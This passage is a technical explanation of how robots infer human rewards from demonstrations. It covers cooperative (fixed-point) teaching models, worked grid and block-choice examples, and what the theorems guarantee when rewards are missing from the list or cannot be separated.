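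In the second experiment, orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a two-point penalty, which gives eight possible reward functions. The 58 participants included in the analysis knew which tiles were safe. Those who only had to do the task took efficient routes. Demonstrators visited a wider variety of safe tiles and returned to tiles they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others. The one-step model described the demonstrators better, while ordinary planning described the others better. Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of routes to a standard learning algorithm that did not model teaching. It inferred the true rewards more accurately from the demonstrators' routes. People evidently teach through their actions, and a robot can benefit from this even if it doesn't model them as teaching. The experiments don't test the full fixed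 point.

The transport group's own example of learning from demonstrations, in *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference*, is a simulation. The grid has three rows and five columns, with possible goals A and B in the top corners and the start in the middle of the bottom row. The data are the moves left, up and right. A move is worth more the closer it brings the teacher to the goal, with a discount factor γ for each step of distance. The distances to the two goals multiply whole columns and cancel, so at the start M is equivalent to [1 γ²; 1 1; γ² 1]. With γ = 0.5, a teacher who wants A makes the following moves:

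| Move | Ordinary teacher | Cooperative teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Up | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Right | 0.11 | 0.13 |

The cooperative teacher makes the ambiguous upward move less often. But she also steps directly away from her goal more often, because the uniform data prior requires a third of all moves to go right. After one move, cooperation raises the success rate only slightly, from 60% to 62%.

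After a move to the left and then one up, the cooperative learner's belief in A is 0.85, and an ordinary learner's is 0.80. The second move is uninformative in M, but the cooperative learner's average belief over the three possible moves must stay at 0.80. A move to the right would lower the belief to 0.59, while another to the left could raise it only to 0.96, so the belief after an upward move must be above 0.80. When the simulated learner's discount factor was wrong by 0.1, its belief was further from the teacher's estimate than an ordinary learner's was.

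None of the value-learning papers above uses the transport theory. Most predate it, and Milli and Dragan's experiments test nothing beyond a robot that expects a one-step teacher. Shuchan Wang extended the theory to several agents in 2022 but mentions value alignment only as a related problem. As of October 2026, no study appears to have applied the transport theory to demonstrations by real people.

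### What each theorem gives the robot

The theorems assume that the list of reward functions is finite and that the robot and the person share M, r and c. They guarantee something about what the robot learns only if the true reward is also on the list and the person teaches at the fixed point.

If the modeller assumes people choose noisily, M has no zeros, so a unique joint plan exists for all priors. This guarantees only that the plan can be calculated, and the robot gets one even when M misdescribes the woman or the list leaves out what she values. If the modeller instead assumes perfect rationality, M contains zeros, and a plan exists only if the priors satisfy the inequalities.

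Noisy choice also makes every entry of the joint plan positive, so no single demonstration can make the robot certain, and the Cooperative Index is always below 1. Suppose the robot only needs to learn whether orange tiles are safe or subtract two points, and the woman can take a route across one orange tile or a route around it. With β = λ = 1 and uniform priors, the cross ratio is e² ≈ 7.4 and the index is 0.61. If the first route crosses five orange tiles, the cross ratio becomes e¹⁰ and the index rises to 0.987. Demonstrators therefore have a reason to walk back and forth over safe tiles, as many of them did.

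The number of different demonstrations also limits the index. With eight reward functions, it can come near 1 only if there are at least eight different trajectories. Even a high index doesn't guarantee a high reward, because the index counts all mistakes equally and some reduce the reward far more than others. In the paperclip example, confusing θ = 0.90 with θ = 0.95 doesn't reduce the reward, since the robot makes ninety paperclips in either case. A robot that mistakes a dangerous tile for a safe one loses points every time it crosses that tile.

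The earlier stability bound limits how far a mismatched table can change the success rate. Here it becomes λβη/2 instead of λδ/2, because an error of η in V shifts the logarithm of M by βη. Small errors about the reward accumulate along a trajectory, so the bound can loosen for longer trajectories even though they carry more evidence. Suppose a dangerous tile deducts 2 points but the robot believes it deducts 2.2, again with β = λ = 1. If no route crosses more than one such tile, η is 0.2 and the success rate changes by at most 10 percentage points. If some routes cross five, η is 1 and the bound grows to 50 points.

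The consistency theorem is the most useful result for learning over several rounds. It shows that the robot's belief in the true reward converges to 1 if M has no zeros and no two proportional columns, and if the woman tracks the robot's belief from the same starting point.

This is a demanding condition when the list is long. Simulations with three and four hypotheses led to a conjecture in the sequential paper that if the learner's prior is within ε of the one the teacher assumes, the learner's long-run success will exceed 1 − ε/c₀(h), where c₀(h) is the prior probability that the teacher assumes for the truth. With eight equally probable reward functions and ε = 0.05, that would guarantee 60%. With a thousand, it would guarantee nothing once ε reaches 0.001. If the robot's actual prior for her reward is 0.0005 instead of 0.001, the upper bound from the section on several rounds caps its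 success at one half.

### Rewards that no demonstration can separate

The ban on proportional columns excludes a common situation. Suppose M(d,h′) = kM(d,h) for every demonstration d, with some positive constant k. Raising the entries to the power λ keeps the two columns proportional. A row step multiplies both entries in a row by the same number, and a column step multiplies each column by a single number, so the columns stay proportional in every later table. After each column step they add up to c(h) and c(h′), which means that in every row their ratio is c(h′)/c(h). The limit has the same ratio, and dividing a row by its sum doesn't change it. Therefore, for every demonstration that has positive probability under the two rewards,

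L(h′|d) / L(h|d) = c(h′) / c(h)

The robot's odds between the two rewards stay the same as they were at the start. In the sequential algorithm, the new beliefs become the next column sums, so the odds stay the same in every later round. At best, the robot becomes certain that one of the two is right and divides its belief between them according to its prior. This remains true if the agents are greedier or reason more deeply about each other.

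With noisy choice, the columns are proportional exactly when V(d,h′) − V(d,h) is the same for every available demonstration. This happens whenever two reward functions differ only about things that can't occur during the lesson. If the woman teaches the robot in her kitchen, she can't show it whether she minds having old letters thrown away, so it will act on its prior when it reaches her desk. To teach it this, she would have to demonstrate at the desk, which adds rows to M, or tell the robot in words.

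Demonstrations can in principle separate rewards that differ only slightly in the available situations, but they do so slowly. If β[V(d,h′) − V(d,h)] has a small standard deviation s under the data prior, the formula for the convergence rate gives about s²/2 per round. Reaching odds of 99 to 1 then takes about 920 demonstrations at s = 0.1 and about 92,000 at s = 0.01.

### Rewards missing from the list

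Suppose the woman in the block example wants only blue, but the robot still considers only "wants only red" and "accepts both". She takes blue, and the robot concludes that she accepts both colours. A literal robot draws the same conclusion, but it expects such a person to take red half the time. Under its model, ten blue choices in a row have a probability of 1 in 1,024, so it has good reason to suspect that something is wrong. At the fixed point, a teacher who accepts both colours always takes blue. A robot that keeps using this plan finds that all ten choices fit perfectly, and it continues to bring her red blocks.

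The problem is general. In round k of the sequential algorithm, let P_k be the joint plan and c_{k−1} the robot's current belief. The probability that the robot gives to the next demonstration, averaged over its belief, is

Σ_h c_{k−1}(h) × P_k(d,h)/c_{k−1}(h) = Σ_h P_k(d,h) = r(d)

because row d of the plan sums to r(d). The probability of a whole series of demonstrations is therefore r(d₁) × … × r(d_k), and neither M nor the list of rewards appears in it. If a modeller compares a list that contains the true reward with one that doesn't, using the same r, both give every possible series exactly the same probability. No amount of data can favour the right list. For an ordinary Bayesian robot, the corresponding probability is Σ_h c(h) M(d₁,h) × … × M(d_k,h), which does depend on the list and can reveal a poor fit.

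The demonstrations may still contradict r, but a mistaken data prior would explain that just as well as a missing reward. If the woman happens to produce each demonstration at the rate in r, the demonstrations give no sign of a problem. She then behaves like the machine in the section on several rounds, which draws meaningless data, and the robot still becomes certain of some reward on its list.

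A modeller could add a column for "something else", but would then have to specify in M how a person with an unlisted reward would act. A safer check is to run an ordinary Bayesian model, based on demonstrations from times when the woman wasn't trying to teach, alongside the cooperative one.

### When the person is not teaching

Suppose the true reward is on the list but the woman is simply taking the blocks she wants. Both rewards are equally likely. The table gives the chance that the robot identifies her reward, averaged over the two.

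| Robot | She teaches at the fixed point | She merely acts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-point robot | 1 | 0.75 |
| Literal robot that draws from its belief | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Literal robot that picks the most probable reward | 1 | 0.75 |

If she merely acts, the fixed-point robot is right whenever she wants only red and half the time when she accepts both, for an average accuracy of 0.75. When a literal robot sees her take red, it assigns a probability of 2/3 to her wanting only red. If it samples its answer from that belief, its average accuracy is 0.67. If it instead picks the more probable reward, it gives the same answers as the fixed-point robot and also averages 0.75.

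The two robots still differ in how confident they are. In a quarter of all cases, the woman accepts both colours and happens to take red. The fixed-point robot then assigns probability 1 to the wrong reward. The literal robot also picks the wrong reward, but gives it a probability of only two thirds.

That doubt is useful if the robot can ask. Suppose a red block is worth 1 to her but fetching it subtracts 0.4, while a blue one is worth 1 only if she accepts both, and fetching it subtracts nothing. After she takes red, either robot would fetch red without asking, for a value of 0.6. If asking subtracts 0.1, the literal robot's expected value from asking is 2/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 1 − 0.1 ≈ 0.63, so it asks. The fixed-point robot doesn't ask because it is already certain of the answer.

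The robot can soften its inference by assigning a probability s to her teaching. After she takes red, its belief that she wants only red is then 2/(3 − s), which is 0.87 at s = 0.7. This works in the example because the robot knows exactly how she would behave whether or not she is teaching.

Real demonstrators are harder to model. Milli and Dragan proved that a literal robot, which assumes people are merely acting, does at least as well with a teacher as a robot that expects teaching does with someone merely acting. The proof assumes that each robot responds optimally to the kind of person it expects and that teaching doesn't make the literal robot do worse. With the demonstrations from the tile experiment, the literal robot did at least as well as the robot that expected teaching, even when people were trying to teach. When that second robot instead assumed a mixture of acting and teaching,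 it predicted people's moves much better, but it didn't infer the reward any more accurately.
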